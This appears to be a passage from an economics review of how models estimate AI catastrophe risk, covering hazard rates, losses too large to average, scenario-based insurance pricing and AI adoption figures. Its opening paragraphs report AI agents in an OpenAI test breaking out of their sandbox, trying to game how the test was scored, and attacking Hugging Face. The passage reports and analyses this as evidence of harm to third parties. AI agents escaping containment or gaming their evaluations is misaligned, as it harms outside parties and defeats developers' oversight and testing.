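In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, working for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation the same day. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it, according to a summary of the investigation in SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI says it did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

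The attack is good evidence for the assumption that deploying AI can harm parties other than the deployer. Hugging Face suffered the harm even though it had not deployed these agents and had no say in how OpenAI controlled them. Pinter cites the case as an example of an externality. The agents' apparent motive also resembles the one in his model.

The attack fits another of Pinter's assumptions less well. He justifies his risk function by assuming that incidents happen independently, at a rate proportional to total diversion, and that each is equally likely to become a common loss. The 700 agents took part in a single attack, so they can't be counted as 700 independent incidents. If agents coordinate more easily as their number grows, the risk may rise faster than his formula allows, but one attack is too little evidence to tell whether it does.

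The attack also does not provide a hazard rate for catastrophe. To estimate one, economists would need to know how many comparable tests or hours of use passed without an incident, and a cybersecurity test is hardly typical of office work. They would also need to know what share of incidents end in catastrophe. Even if 30 attacks like this one had all ended without a catastrophe, the true share could still be as high as 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Developers also change their controls after an incident, so the old rate may no longer apply.

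Failures that don't involve AI can supply some of the missing evidence. When the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update in 2024, Tully and colleagues detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied. The figure measures how far one fault can spread among organisations that share a supplier. This spread is easier to measure than the chance that the fault occurs.

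### Losses too large to average

Modellers need to know the average size of disasters as well as how often they happen, and for some kinds of loss no amount of ordinary data will provide that average. Suppose the chance that a disaster causes a loss greater than x is 1/xᵃ, for any x above 1. If a is 1.1, the average loss is 11. If a is 0.9, the average is infinite, because the chance of larger losses falls too slowly as their size increases. An estimate of a from 50 disasters would have a standard error of about 0.14, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart.

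Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that limited data alone can create this problem. In his model, future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. Allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes much more likely than any single bell curve would suggest. Under a standard utility function in which consuming nothing is infinitely bad, society would then give up almost anything today for a little more consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman gets a finite answer by using the value people place on survival to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

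The AI models assume that losses are finite. Jones counts death as zero utility, so each person's loss from extinction is large but finite. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a risk-neutral planner and yearly damage of at most five times a sector's output. They have no data for that multiple, yet their answer depends on it, much as Weitzman's depends on his limit.

*Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. A society might reasonably give up 60 per cent of its consumption to avert either of two disasters, but it cannot give up 120 per cent to avert both. Large projects make people poorer, which raises the cost of the next one. Jones's 2025 model of safety spending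 considers only AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause this century at 15 per cent if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 10 per cent for one caused by AI.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone could estimate the damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's model before a disaster, and propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government already makes insurers price attacks that have never happened. One exercise describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

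For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to be independent. They argue that detail can calm people as well as alarm them, because a vague fear may look much less likely once someone has to spell out each step. Estimates based only on past events leave out anything that has not happened yet.

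The proposal would improve on inputs that the modeller simply picks. But insurers would have almost no past claims to check their prices for AI catastrophes against, whereas they have such claims for fires and floods. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that scenario writers cannot cover what they fail to imagine. In the simplest version of their mathematics, disasters arrive at a constant rate, and the size of each is independent of how many there are. This version would supply numbers for a model with a fixed hazard rate, like Acemoglu and Lensman's. If a model instead derives the risk from AI use or safety spending, the underwriters would have to price every scenario several times, at different levels of that use or spending.

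### Are firms already moving faster than the model advises?

Actual adoption is one quantity economists can observe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, no sector should use the new technology for the first 18 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, or for the first 9 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that would mean waiting until about 2040 or 2031, respectively.

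*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late April 2026, 19.8 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks, and 23 per cent expected to do so within six months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI was 35 per cent in March.

This does not show that firms are ignoring the danger, because using AI is a much smaller step than adoption in the model, where a sector switches all its production to the new technology and may be unable to go back. The Census Bureau counts a firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot as a user, but that firm can cancel its subscription tomorrow. The count also depends on which uses the survey asks about. In October 2025, when the Bureau still asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, the share was 10 per cent.

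Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring what the model means by switching. They had a language model grade the annual reports of the large companies in the S&P 500 from 1, for no sign of adoption, to 5, for AI that is central to the firm's strategy and results. In 2025, 11 per cent of the firms scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, for using AI in production and expecting financial results from it. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5 per cent. Two thirds of the firms in these groups were technology firms. However, a company that makes AI central to its strategy may still be able to abandon it.

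Even the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would let some sectors switch to a new technology immediately if it started out much better than the old one. Early adoption of AI could therefore mean that it was already useful, that firms bear too little of the risk, or that they can easily reverse their choice. Adoption figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Slow adoption would be just as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues mention the risks in Acemoglu and Lensman's model as one reason firms hold back, but they also say that AI is not yet accurate enough and that reorganising work around it is difficult. Either problem would slow adoption even if AI were perfectly safe.

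In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume a one-half chance that a sector cannot return to its old methods after adopting AI. When an AI service fails for a day, some firms presumably go back to their old methods while others stop work. Records of which firms could go back, and how long it took them, would give economists a first estimate of that chance. Such records would be more useful for the model than another count of users.
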